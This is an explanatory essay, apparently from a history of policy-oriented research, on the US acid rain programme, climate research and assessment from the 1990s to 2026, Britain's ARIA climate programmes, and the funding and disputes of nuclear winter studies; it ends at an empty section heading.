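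An experiment can answer only a narrow question. Rasmussen's team tried to cover every important way a reactor core could melt, while Rowe and Martin tested one virus in one species of bacterium. When NIH relaxed its rules for thousands of other genes, it still had to rely on specialists' judgement that those genes would be no more dangerous.

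## 1980 to today: acid rain and climate research meant to guide legislation

Congress set up a research programme on acid rain in 1980 and another on climate change in 1990, both to help it decide on policy. The acid rain programme cost more than half a billion dollars and issued its final reports after Congress had passed the law they were supposed to inform. The climate programme has lasted much longer, but critics have complained since the early 1990s that it was repeating the acid rain programme's mistake with a larger budget.

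### The acid rain programme

Coal-burning power stations and motor vehicles emit sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which turn into acids in the air and fall in rain, snow, fog and dust. By the 1970s fish were disappearing from lakes in Scandinavia, Canada and the north-eastern United States. Scientists suspected that much of the acid in the American lakes came from old power stations in the Midwest, hundreds of miles away. Cleaning up those power stations would raise electricity bills and threaten mining jobs in one region, while most of the benefit would go to other states and to Canada.

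The Acid Precipitation Act of 1980 put off a decision on acid rain and created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which had ten years to study the causes of acid rain and its environmental, social and economic effects. NAPAP also had to report every January with any recommendations it had developed.

A dozen federal agencies took part in the programme, and five paid for nearly all the work. Their combined spending rose from about $17 million in 1982 to about $85 million in 1987, according to *Acid Rain* (1987), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress. The EPA contributed about 60% of the total and chaired the council of agency heads that directed the programme. Separate task groups studied subjects such as emissions, lakes, forests and building materials, and one group was responsible for turning their results into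 something Congress could use.

NAPAP's clearest results were about lakes. In *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border* (1992), David Schindler, a University of Alberta ecologist who had acidified Canadian lakes as an experiment, praised a study that reconstructed the history of lakes from their mud. Diatoms, which are algae with glassy shells, tolerate only a narrow range of acidity, so the species in each dated layer of mud show how acidic the water was at the time. Most of the naturally more acidic lakes in the Adirondack mountains of New York had become even more acidic during the twentieth century, and the timing matched acid rain better than changes in land use. NAPAP concluded that acid rain was responsible for roughly half to three-quarters of the acidic lakes and streams in the eastern states, and that lakes would recover fairly quickly if sulphur emissions fell. However, acid rain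 alone could explain only about a third of the fish losses in the Adirondacks.

The evidence of harm to forests was weaker. NAPAP found no widespread decline that it could attribute to acid rain, although there was good evidence of harm to red spruce high in the northern Appalachians. A reported slowdown in the growth of southern pines led to a long argument, because trees also grow more slowly as they age and become crowded. Peterson and Shriner (2004), in *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface*, write that nearly everyone familiar with the data came to regard prolonged drought as the largest cause. Crops seemed to suffer very little. Experiments, mostly on soybeans, suggested that the nitrogen in the rain might even act as a mild fertiliser.

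### Why the results missed the law

In November 1990 the Clean Air Act Amendments required power stations to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by about half. The final assessment of the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) came too late for the debate over the law.

NAPAP had planned to publish assessments in 1985, 1987 and 1989. By the autumn of 1985 it had spent $6.7 million on them and had drafted all of the first except the executive summary. Then the agencies hired a new director of research, Laurence Kulp, a geochemist who had analysed human bone for Project Sunshine in the 1950s and later run research for a timber company. Kulp thought the draft had too many gaps and assumptions, and began to rewrite it. He promised the finished assessment for the spring of 1986, then October, then the end of the year, and finally June 1987. Several officials told GAO that he was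 slowing the work by approving every detail himself, while Kulp blamed a shortage of staff and his own inexperience in government. The official who had coordinated the draft said it could have come out in December 1985.

The agencies were slow to review even routine documents. The annual report for 1985 went to 59 officials in 12 agencies and to four presidential appointees, and came out 13 months after the legal deadline. None of the annual reports GAO examined contained a recommendation. The head of the EPA explained in April 1986 that the administration did not believe anyone could reasonably decide on further controls while the science was so uncertain. The agencies answered to a president who opposed new controls, so they had little reason to hurry or to recommend any.

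NAPAP neglected economics most, although the law required economic research. Before October 1985 it spent about $300,000 a year studying the economic effects of acid rain, less than 0.5% of its 1985 budget. Two economists did most of this research, and NAPAP did not replace them when their appointments ended. The abandoned draft had estimated that acid rain did $0.7 billion to $6.7 billion of damage a year to paint, stone and other materials, with a best guess of $2.25 billion. It also estimated that acid rain cost anglers in the Adirondacks $0.7 million to $12 million a year. Reviewers found that the equations behind the materials estimate were unreliable. Kulp then decided not to fund more economics until scientists had measured the physical effects. Some of his colleagues worried that the public would quote rough figures without the caveats.

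GAO answered that even rough economic estimates could show where more science was needed, and the draft's figures support this. Its best guess for damage to materials was almost 200 times its highest figure for losses to Adirondack fishing. The fishing figure left out what people would pay to preserve life in lakes they never visit, but a difference that large was still a good reason to find out how fast acid rain damages paint.

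When the first assessment finally appeared in 1987, its executive summary played the problem down. According to Schindler, it counted a lake as damaged only if its pH was below 5. (Each one-point drop in pH means ten times as much acid.) Studies in several countries had already found harm below pH 6. Schindler's group had acidified a lake from pH 6.5 to just above 5, and the lake lost about a third of its species. NAPAP would have called that lake undamaged. The summary also left out the diatom evidence. Kulp resigned, and an official later retracted the summary before Congress. Pielke and Betsill note that many scientists thought the chapters it summarized were first-rate. Misleading summaries had also accompanied the studies of supersonic aircraft and reactor safety.

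A better NAPAP assessment in 1985 or 1987 might have changed the size or timing of the emission cuts, but probably not the decision to make them. NAPAP's first director believed that publishing the 1985 assessment on time would have kept the programme in step with Congress. But Congress already had a usable assessment from its own Office of Technology Assessment. *Acid Rain and Transported Air Pollutants* (1984) weighed the risks to the environment against the costs of cleaning up, six years before the law. The political obstacles disappeared later, after George H. W. Bush promised to act on acid rain in his 1988 campaign and, the following January, a senator from Maine replaced one from coal-mining West Virginia as majority leader.

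Politics may also have delayed the programme's end. A former head of NOAA, one of the five main sponsors, said that the Bush administration was in no hurry to publish a final assessment that did not support every part of its bill. Kulp himself opposed the proposals in Congress, and in an article that winter he called them a "crash effort" that would cost tens of billions of dollars.

### Was it worth half a billion dollars?

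An Oversight Review Board looked back at the programme in 1991. Its members included Kenneth Arrow, whose theory explains why markets underinvest in research, and the ecologist Simon Levin. Levin (1992), in *Orchestrating Environmental Research and Assessment*, reports that the members disagreed widely about how successful NAPAP had been. The board hoped that there would "not be many NAPAPs in the nation's future", but its members agreed on advice for future programmes, including to "give assessment primacy", to publish interim assessments at regular intervals and to let outsiders oversee the whole programme. NAPAP had spent less than a tenth of its money on assessment. GAO records that NAPAP had also turned down its suggestion of an external scientific committee, arguing that such reviews took too long and that outside experts already checked its main products.

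Milton Russell, the economist who chaired the board, judged the science more favourably. In *NAPAP*, he called the programme a long-term scientific success but a short-term policy disappointment, with "virtually nil" influence on the 1990 law. He blamed the lack of assessment and poor communication, but also politicians who wanted a law more than they wanted a full account of the issues.

Schindler thought the science itself was a mediocre return on $570 million. He found some of it very good but could identify no real breakthrough. NAPAP sent helicopters to sample lakes across the country, yet in ten years it set up no long-term study of how fast lakes were acidifying, which was one of the main points in dispute. His own group had built a wetland acidification experiment for less than $50,000 and ran it for less than $100,000 a year. NAPAP started its own watershed experiment in 1988, at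 a cost of several million dollars, and cancelled it within months. Schindler was not a neutral judge, since NAPAP had refused to pay for American scientists to join his group's work, and he admitted that he had read only part of its output. But his complaint about long-term studies still holds, because nobody can take the missing measurements now.

Gene Likens, one of the scientists who had shown that acid rain was widespread in North America, described NAPAP as "'big' science on a forced march". He objected that NAPAP could not reject bad work as a journal does, because it had to publish something on every assigned topic. He wanted 15 to 20% of the money in such programmes to go to projects that scientists propose themselves.

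The board wanted research to follow the needs of decision-makers more closely, while Likens and Schindler wanted managers to interfere less. Levin showed that these demands are compatible if a programme separates research from assessment. Scientists do their best work when they choose their own problems, but an assessment needs an organiser, a list of questions and a deadline. NAPAP instead managed the research closely and let the assessment fall behind schedule.

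Edward Rubin, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the final assessment's treatment of costs and benefits in *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*. He acknowledged the scientific contributions but found important gaps in the parts that mattered most for policy. Burtraw, Krupnick and colleagues (1998) later estimated, in *The Costs and Benefits of Reducing Acid Rain*, that the benefits of the 1990 controls would be several times their cost. Most of the benefits would come from fewer early deaths, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that people breathe in. The benefits to lakes and forests, on which NAPAP had spent so much, looked small beside these, although the economists had not modelled them fully. In 1987 GAO had listed the economics of health effects among the studies that outside reviewers and economists wanted but NAPAP was not doing. A rough comparison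 of possible benefits in 1982 might have moved money towards health research while there was still time to use the results.

Even so, some of the programme's work proved useful later. Scientists used the helicopter survey that Schindler called a snapshot as the baseline for measuring the effect of the 1990 law, and they found a large fall in sulphur deposition. The economists in 1998 used a model developed for NAPAP. The programme itself continued after 1990, and its *Biennial Report to Congress* was the first official evaluation of the new controls' costs and benefits.

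The programme also changed how the government tracks the health of its forests. Peterson and Shriner credit it with starting a monitoring network, which the Forest Service later merged into its national inventory, and with introducing formal quality checks. One 104-page report on experiments with tree seedlings had 17 reviewers, and the reply to their comments ran to 60 pages. Both men worked for the Forest Service, so their account may be generous, but the network and the checks exist. Such thorough review suits a scientific record that people will use for decades, but it takes too long to apply to every page of an assessment with a deadline.

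### The Global Change Research Act

The day after he signed the clean air law, President Bush signed the Global Change Research Act of 1990. It gave a legal basis to the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates the climate research of more than a dozen agencies. The Act required the programme to advance understanding and to "provide usable information on which to base policy decisions relating to global change". Congress did not define "usable" and left the programme's managers to interpret it, as *Defining "usable" science* (2007) points out.

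The programme's first strategic plan already had a different emphasis. Its goal was a "predictive understanding" of the whole Earth system, according to the National Academies' *Accomplishments of the U.S. Global Change Research Program* (2017). This understanding would establish the scientific basis for policy, so the planners expected better predictions to lead to usable information.

Rubin's *Global warming research* predicted that climate research would repeat the experience of NAPAP, producing a lot of good science that had little to do with the decisions governments would face in the next ten years. Lave, Dowlatabadi and colleagues' *Uncertainties of Climate Change*, a short article that Rubin co-wrote, made the same forecast. Lester Lave was an economist, and Granger Morgan, another co-author, specialised in how people make decisions under uncertainty. They wanted the programme to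 begin with the choices governments had to make and work back to the facts that could change those choices.

By the early 2000s the United States had spent more than $20 billion on the US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP). In *Wanted*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and his colleague Daniel Sarewitz argued that better decisions about climate depended very little on reducing uncertainty, since governments routinely make economic and foreign policy without reliable forecasts. Pielke (2004), in *USGCRP and Policy Relevance*, added that the programme's managers avoided policy because doing so was safer for them politically. A later review by the National Academies supported part of this criticism, finding that the biggest gap in the research was the human side of climate change, including how people could adapt and who was most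 vulnerable.

In the managers' defense, much of the money went to satellites, which had other uses and did work that economists could not have done. The Act also gave outsiders a way to complain by requiring a national assessment at least every four years. The government delivered the first in 2000 and then missed the next deadline. Environmental groups sued in 2006, which nobody had done over the acid rain research, and the following year a federal court ordered the administration to produce the overdue assessment.

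### One number in forty years

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. Scientists have estimated it repeatedly since 1979, so the estimates are a good test of whether research reduced the uncertainty.

| Year | Who made the estimate | Range (°C) | Best estimate (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | US National Academy of Sciences | 1.5–4.5 | about 3 |
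| 1990 | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5 | about 3 |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5 | none agreed |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4 | 3 |

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It took the range of results from two early climate models and widened it to allow for what the models left out. In 2013, after 34 years and many billions of dollars of research, the IPCC gave the same range. Lave and his colleagues had predicted that research would do little to help decisions in the next decade, and by this measure their prediction held for two decades.

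Researchers narrowed the range of estimates for climate sensitivity by combining different kinds of evidence. In 2020 Steven Sherwood, Mark Webb and colleagues compared the physics of clouds and other processes that amplify or dampen warming, the temperature record since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. Each kind of evidence alone is consistent with a wide range of values, but if the three are independent, fewer values fit all of them. A sensitivity below 2°C is hard to reconcile with how clouds respond to warming, and a very high one would have made the last ice age colder than it was. The IPCC relied heavily on this approach in 2021, when some of the newest models were giving sensitivities above 5°C.

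By then governments had made their main commitments. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, when the range of estimates for climate sensitivity was still about as wide as in 1979. This supports Pielke and Sarewitz's claim that policymakers do not wait for precise forecasts before making decisions. However, the same models and measurements also showed that people were warming the climate. In 1990 the IPCC could not yet say whether people had caused the observed warming, and by 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. That finding probably mattered more to governments than the exact sensitivity.

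### Ten trillion dollars for a better estimate

Chris Hope, an economist at Cambridge, tried in 2015 to calculate what a narrower range for climate sensitivity would be worth. He used a related quantity, the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Doubling at that rate takes about 70 years, and the oceans are still warming at that point, so the figure is lower than climate sensitivity.

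Hope ran a computer model many times, varying every uncertain input, to find the path of global emissions with the lowest expected cost, including both climate damage and emissions cuts. He then roughly halved the uncertainty about the transient climate response and repeated the calculation. Better choices saved $10.3 trillion in today's value (in 2005 dollars) if the answer came in time to adjust emissions in 2020, and $9.7 trillion if it came by 2030. The ten-year delay reduced the benefit by only about 6% because governments can keep adjusting emissions for a century. When Congress rewrites a law only once in a generation, as with acid rain, research that misses the date loses far more of its value.

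Hope's calculation assumes that one sensible planner runs the world. Governments do not follow the cheapest path of emissions now, and information is worth nothing to a government that ignores it. The damage estimates in such models are also very uncertain, and the result depends on how much weight the models give to people in the future. But even if there were only one chance in a hundred that governments would act on the information, it would still be worth about $100 billion, several times what the American programme had spent by the time Pielke and Sarewitz criticised it.

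Something close to Hope's improvement has happened. The IPCC's likely range for the transient response narrowed by about half, from 1.0 to 2.5°C in 2013 to 1.4 to 2.2°C in 2021. No government announced a change to its emissions target as a result, and global emissions from fossil fuels went on to reach new records. One reason is that the answer was close to what people already expected. The value of information is an average over all the answers a study might give, and most of it comes from the surprising ones. A response near 1°C would have been a reason to relax targets, and one near 2.5°C a reason to cut emissions much faster, but an answer in the middle mostly confirmed existing plans.

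### An assessor that pays for no research

The IPCC, set up in 1988 by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, assesses climate research but does not fund any. Every few years it recruits hundreds of scientists to review published research without pay. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and answered some 78,000 comments. Government delegates then approved the summary line by line.

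This procedure is even slower than NAPAP's reviews, but the governments that approve a summary cannot easily disown it. It can work quickly when somebody asks a precise question. In Paris in 2015, governments asked the IPCC to report by 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on how emissions would have to change to stay within that limit. Few researchers had studied a limit that low, and the request led many to start. The report came out on time, in October 2018, and concluded that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050. The British government asked its advisers what this meant for the country, and in June 2019 Parliament made net zero by 2050 a legal duty.

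The IPCC depends on research that others choose to fund, so if nobody has funded work on a question, it can report only that little is known. It also does not recommend policies, and its global reports are often too general for a city planning its drains or a state managing its reservoirs. The American national assessments were supposed to provide more specific information.

### The American programme after 2025

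In April 2025 the Trump administration ended the contract that supplied most of the staff of the Global Change Research Program's coordinating office. Later that month it dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers writing the sixth national assessment. The programme's website went offline at the end of June, along with the five earlier assessments, although copies remain elsewhere. In January 2026 the president ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

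The research has fared better than the assessment. Congress rejected most of the deep cuts the administration wanted for science at NASA and the National Science Foundation in 2026, and it kept NOAA's research office. Agencies therefore still run satellites and award grants. Some institutions remain in danger. In December 2025 the administration announced that it would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which maintains one of the main American climate models.

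The coordinating office and the assessment cost very little compared with the research, but they were the parts the Act had created to help people make decisions. Two scientific societies have invited papers for a collection to keep the work going. The collection can preserve new findings, but no agency has to respond to it. The Act is still in force and the next assessment is due in late 2027, but it may take another lawsuit to make the government meet that date.

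### Britain pays for warnings and for cooling

The British government created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2023 to fund research that other sponsors would find too risky. Its programme directors choose their own questions. Two of its programmes, with a combined budget of almost £140 million, deal with what might happen if emissions are cut too slowly.

Forecasting Tipping Points has £81 million over five years. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change continues even if the warming that started it stops. The directors chose two candidates, the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and a collapse of the subpolar gyre, a ring of ocean currents south of Greenland that helps keep north-western Europe mild. More than two dozen teams are developing cheaper instruments for these places, better models, and statistical methods that might give early warning. Many of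 the methods are designed to detect slower recovery from disturbances, because a system close to a threshold tends to take longer to return to normal, which makes its fluctuations larger and longer.

Researchers disagree about whether this works for oceans and ice sheets. In 2023 two Danish researchers used such signs to predict that a larger system of Atlantic currents would probably collapse around the middle of this century. The following year Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues showed that small changes in the assumptions or in the treatment of old, patchy data could move such predicted dates by centuries or more. Their criticism is a good argument for ARIA's new instruments, but the instruments will have to stay in place for much longer than five years, which is too short a time to reveal a slow change in how the ocean recovers. ARIA expects to show that a warning system is possible, and some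 other agency will have to run it for decades, which no agency did properly for the seismograph network of the 1960s.

Exploring Climate Cooling has a budget of £56.8 million and has caused far more argument. In May 2025 ARIA announced 21 projects on ways to cool the Earth or slow the loss of ice. Most involve only models, laboratory work or studies of ethics and law, but five include small outdoor experiments. Some researchers will pump seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it, and others will spray fine droplets of seawater to make clouds reflect more sunlight. Another team plans to carry a few milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere by balloon and bring it back, to see how the material changes there. ARIA requires an environmental assessment and local consultation before the outdoor experiments can begin, and says it will not pay for deployment. The government says it has no plans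 to use such methods.

Raymond Pierrehumbert, a physicist at Oxford, and the American climatologist Michael Mann attacked the programme shortly before the projects were announced. They regard cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight as a dangerous distraction that treats a symptom. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so people would have to keep up the cooling for just as long. If they stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two. Critics also fear that oil companies and reluctant governments will use the prospect of a remedy as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

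One government's research on cooling the climate may weaken another's resolve to cut emissions, or give a third the means to act alone. The simple theory of the value of information excludes such harm because it assumes a single decision-maker, who can ignore the result. ARIA replies that governments may one day consider cooling in an emergency, and would then have to decide with very little evidence. This is a reasonable case for finding out early which methods fail. For example, a modest field test could show whether thickened ice melts just as fast the next summer.

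The outdoor tests cannot show how cooling the whole planet would change rainfall in different countries, which is the question that worries many of them most. Short of actually cooling the planet, only models can address it. A cheap test could still rule out a method before anyone comes to rely on it, but a positive result from a square kilometre of ice or a few milligrams of dust would leave the largest risks untested.

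## 1983 to today: the climatic effects of nuclear war

A large nuclear war would set cities on fire, and the smoke might cool the climate enough to ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the fighting. Scientists have called this hypothesis nuclear winter since 1983. Nobody can test it at full scale, so researchers rely on computer models and measurements of smaller fires. American agencies paid for a few years of research in the 1980s, but the work dwindled before anyone had measured some of the most important quantities.

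### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires across many square kilometres. Burning oil, asphalt, plastic and wood produce black soot, which hot air carries upwards. If the soot stays in the lower atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot that reaches it can stay for years. The soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which lifts it higher. Winds then spread it around the hemisphere, and perhaps the whole globe.

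With less sunlight, the land cools and less water evaporates, so less rain falls. Crops can fail even when the cooling is much milder than a real winter, because a cold spell at the wrong time or a slightly shorter growing season may be enough.

The study that gave nuclear winter its name estimated the smoke by multiplying four quantities:

smoke = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × share of the burned fuel that becomes smoke

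A fifth quantity, the share of the smoke that reaches the stratosphere, largely determines how long the cooling lasts. Suppose each of the five quantities could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all the errors shift the result in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. If they are independent, some will cancel, and a typical error is closer to a factor of five.

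The amount of soot overhead determines how much sunlight gets through. In the simplest model,

share of direct sunlight that gets through = e^(−τ)

where τ, the optical depth, is proportional to the amount of soot. At τ = 3, about 5% of the light gets through. Twice as much soot would cut that to 0.25%, but the ground would be very dark either way. A tenth as much soot would let through 74%. So an error of a factor of two may not matter much after a very large war, while an error of a factor of ten can decide whether there is a catastrophe at all. Gaps in the smoke are important too. If the same soot covered only half the sky, twice as thickly, about half the sunlight would get through instead of 5%.

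### The 1983 study and its launch

Until the 1980s, studies of the long-term effects of nuclear war dealt with fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. In 1982 Paul Crutzen, the chemist who had warned that nitrogen oxides could damage the ozone layer, and John Birks of the University of Colorado suggested that smoke from burning forests and cities might block enough sunlight to stop plants growing across much of the northern hemisphere, but they did not calculate temperatures.

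Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan estimated the climatic effects of nuclear war in *Nuclear winter*, which *Science* published on 23 December 1983. They adapted models developed to study volcanic eruptions. Their main scenario had 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons (5 billion tons of TNT), which produced 225 million tons of smoke. In this scenario, the average temperature over northern land fell to −23°C after three weeks and took three months to rise above freezing, according to *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile but detailed article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

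Another scenario used only 100 megatons, all of it on cities, and the cooling was nearly as bad. Reason pointed out that this war had a fiftieth of the explosive power of the larger war but about half as many explosions over cities. The cities in this scenario also held twice as much fuel and gave off more smoke. The comparison showed that burning cities mattered much more than megatons, but the changed assumptions about fuel and smoke made the small war look worse.

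NASA employed three of the five authors, so the government paid for a good part of the science. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the agency worried about political retaliation against its budget, and that the director of the laboratory where the three worked dropped his objections only after Sagan intervened.

Private foundations backed the public launch. In April 1983 the organisers of a conference on the findings hired a public relations firm, Porter & Novelli, for a campaign that eventually cost $100,000. Sagan, already famous from television, described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October, almost eight weeks before the paper appeared. *Reason* likened this sequence to stock-market manipulation, which was unfair to Sagan and his co-authors because they had shown a draft to other scientists at a closed meeting in April. But the public heard the conclusion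 before most scientists could check the assumptions.

Based on the findings, Sagan (1983) called in *Foreign Affairs* for cutting the world's nuclear arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe, which he put at 500 to 2,000 warheads. According to *Nuclear Winter* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, scientists could not establish any such number. They thought a threshold, if there was one, would more likely be an amount of smoke and dust.

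The size of the effect was also in dispute. The 1983 model treated the planet as either all land or all ocean, so it left out the heat that oceans give to the land. It also used average temperatures for the whole year, although a war in July would do far more harm to northern crops than one in January. Later models dealt with both problems. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a history from a Johns Hopkins laboratory that works for the Defense Department, reports that many of these models found less drastic effects, though most still found significant effects worldwide. In models from the early 1990s, the land cooled by 10 to 20°C on average. *Climate and Smoke* (1990), by the original team of Turco, Toon and colleagues, described the 1983 figures as first-order estimates.

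An international committee of scientists concluded in September 1985 that the indirect effects of a large nuclear war could do more harm worldwide than the explosions. Mark Harwell, an ecologist who worked on the study, said that starvation in Ethiopia and Sudan gave a better picture of the world after a nuclear war than Hiroshima did (Los Angeles Times, 1985). If he was right, finding out how much cooling crops could withstand was at least as important as predicting the temperature more exactly.

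### The American research programme

The government took the hypothesis seriously at first. In a 1983 internal study, its weapons laboratory at Livermore estimated that a full-scale war could cut the light reaching the ground in the northern hemisphere by 90% or more and cool the continents by up to 30°C. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, publicised the study in 2024, and Portside (2024) reprinted its summary.

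Early in 1983, before the public launch, the Defense Department had asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the climatic effects of nuclear war. The Academy's National Research Council reported in December 1984 that severe effects were plausible but that it had no confidence in any particular figure. It recommended more research and said that any analysis of nuclear war should take the possibility into account. GAO gives the Academy's estimate of the summer cooling as 50 to 77°F, apparently because it converted a drop of 10 to 25°C as if it were a thermometer reading. A drop of that size is 18 to 45°F.

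In February 1984 the president's science adviser, George Keyworth, asked for a plan to reduce the uncertainties. A panel of federal and university scientists wrote the plan, and the government published a version of it as NOAA's *Interagency Research Report for Assessing Climatic Effects of Nuclear War* (1985). The panel's draft also described what research could be done at different budget levels in fiscal year 1986.

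| | Spent in 1985 | Extra in 1986, middle option | Extra in 1986, largest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field studies of fires | $0.15 million | $0.7 million | $2.5 million |
| Global climate modelling | $1.05 million | $0.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Impact studies | $0.05 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million |
| Whole programme | $3.5 million | $4 million | $10.5 million |

In 1986 the administration approved an extra $2 million for nuclear winter research, for a total of $5.5 million. The panel had considered up to $50 million in new money over five years. In 1987 the government spent about 15 times as much on acid rain research as it had approved for nuclear winter the year before.

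The small increase was a particular problem for fire research. Observing one large fire cost between $400,000 and $1 million, and some scientists told GAO that the extra money could not support much of this work once other needs were met. The Defense Nuclear Agency planned some large fires anyway. Science Musings (1986) describes a forest fire experiment in California that researchers hoped would improve their estimates of soot. But a forest contains no plastics, asphalt or fuel tanks, so it is a poor guide to how a city would burn.

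The plan for 1986 also left out biology. Officials in the White House science office considered it secondary, although the international committee had just identified failed harvests as perhaps the worst consequence. The acid rain programme had similarly neglected the economics of health. A 1988 interagency study of nuclear war did project severe disruption of food production, processing and distribution.

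The drafters wanted a full-time manager for the programme. Instead they got a coordinating committee that could advise the agencies but had no control over their money. The White House science office also asked GAO to delete the larger budget options from its report, claiming it had provided them in confidence. GAO refused, because many people already knew about the options and officials had objected only after seeing the draft report.

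### Why the research stopped

Publication on nuclear winter had essentially stopped by 1994 and did not resume until 2007. Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics. But on their count, publications had already dropped to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up. The end of the Cold War therefore better explains why the field did not recover than why it first declined.

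Politicians meanwhile used the hypothesis to support policies they already favoured. President Reagan cited it in favour of his missile defence programme, and Soviet officials cited it against the American idea of a limited nuclear war. The Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that the hypothesis only strengthened the case for deterrence. Research was of little use to officials who did not expect any result to change their plans.

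By then the scientists had greatly improved their climate models but still knew little about the fires that would supply the soot.

| Quantity | Basis for many early estimates | Still needed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the target area | Rough figures for land use and combustible materials | Surveys of likely targets |
| Fuel burned | Past fires | Better knowledge of when a city fire becomes a firestorm |
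| Soot produced | Past fires and tests of burning materials | Better data on large urban fires |
| Height the soot reaches | Often assumed to spread evenly up to 9–11 km | Better models of how smoke rises |
| Soot removed by rain | Past fires | Better models of rain inside the smoke |

The second column of gaps comes from Scouras and colleagues, who were still calling for this research some thirty years after its funding ended. A firestorm is a fire so intense that it draws in wind from every side and sends smoke up in a single plume. Whether one forms affects both how much fuel burns and how high the soot rises. Researchers can survey the fuel in a city without a supercomputer, although they cannot measure how a city burns after a nuclear attack unless one happens.

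### Regional wars and a dispute over fire

The research revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and their colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan using about a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, the area burned at Hiroshima. In their model, the resulting 5 million tonnes of soot cooled the world by about 1.25°C for several years and cut rainfall by about 10%. A companion study modelled a war between the United States and Russia, in which 150 million tonnes of soot cooled the world by 7 to 8°C and cut rainfall by 45%.

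National Science Foundation grants supported the first of these studies, though none was specifically for nuclear winter. Later sponsors included a Swiss foreign ministry task force on disarmament and Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons. Two funders of AI research have also supported the field. Open Philanthropy began funding Robock and Toon's work in 2017, and the Future of Life Institute made grants later. Open Philanthropy's money allowed researchers to study the effects on oceans, fisheries, farming and trade, which the American plan of 1985 had largely neglected. One of the resulting papers, by Lili Xia and colleagues in 2022, estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These figures depend on assumptions about the soot and on whether countries would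 keep trading food.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, reexamined a study of nuclear war between India and Pakistan that Michael Mills had published with Toon and Robock. That study had found a maximum cooling of 1.6°C. Reisner's group used the same war scenario and climate model, but instead of assuming that the soot would reach the upper atmosphere, they simulated the fire and calculated how high the soot would rise. Much less of it got high enough to last, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

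Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was not typical of a mass fire in a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city. With more fuel, a firestorm might have formed and carried more soot upwards. Reason had claimed in 1985 that most experts considered firestorms unlikely after a nuclear explosion.

A third group, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, also simulated the fires. They found that the soot rose higher than in earlier studies, and that the effect on the climate was larger than Los Alamos had calculated but did not last as long as Mills's group had calculated. They also tested how the result changed with the amount of fuel. The disagreement is largely about fuel and firestorms, so running the climate models again will not settle it.

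Both sides have outside interests. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and the agency that runs the American weapons programme paid for its study. Robock and Toon have campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and some of the later funders share that aim. But Livermore also designs weapons, and its result fell between the other two, so the sponsors' interests cannot explain the whole disagreement.

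### A field with few funders

The wider field of nuclear policy depended heavily on one funder, the MacArthur Foundation, which provided $460 million for nuclear security over three decades and another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. Most of this paid for policy research, training and talks between governments and experts, so the foundation's withdrawal had little direct effect on climate modelling. But the grants supported many of the organisations that might bring the modellers' results to officials.

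Early in 2021 the foundation announced that it would stop funding nuclear security work. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* explains that the foundation's large programmes had time limits, and that it decided to wind this one down after a midpoint review. It spent a further $30 million over three years to ease its exit and made its last grants in 2022. By its own estimate, it had been supplying about 45% of the philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues.

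Toma (2022) estimated that MacArthur's departure would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, even counting new funders, which was half of what the foundation had been spending each year in its final programme. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding* reported in 2024 that the foundation had closed several large programmes within a few years, and that nuclear grantees had the hardest time because they had so few other places to apply. An evaluation for the foundation concluded that it had left "at a sensitive moment". Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a year after the foundation announced its departure.

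A foundation can change its priorities faster than a government, and its grantees cannot appeal to a legislature. MacArthur gave more warning than most foundations do, but the greater weakness was that so many organisations depended on one board's decision.

### The National Academies and the United Nations

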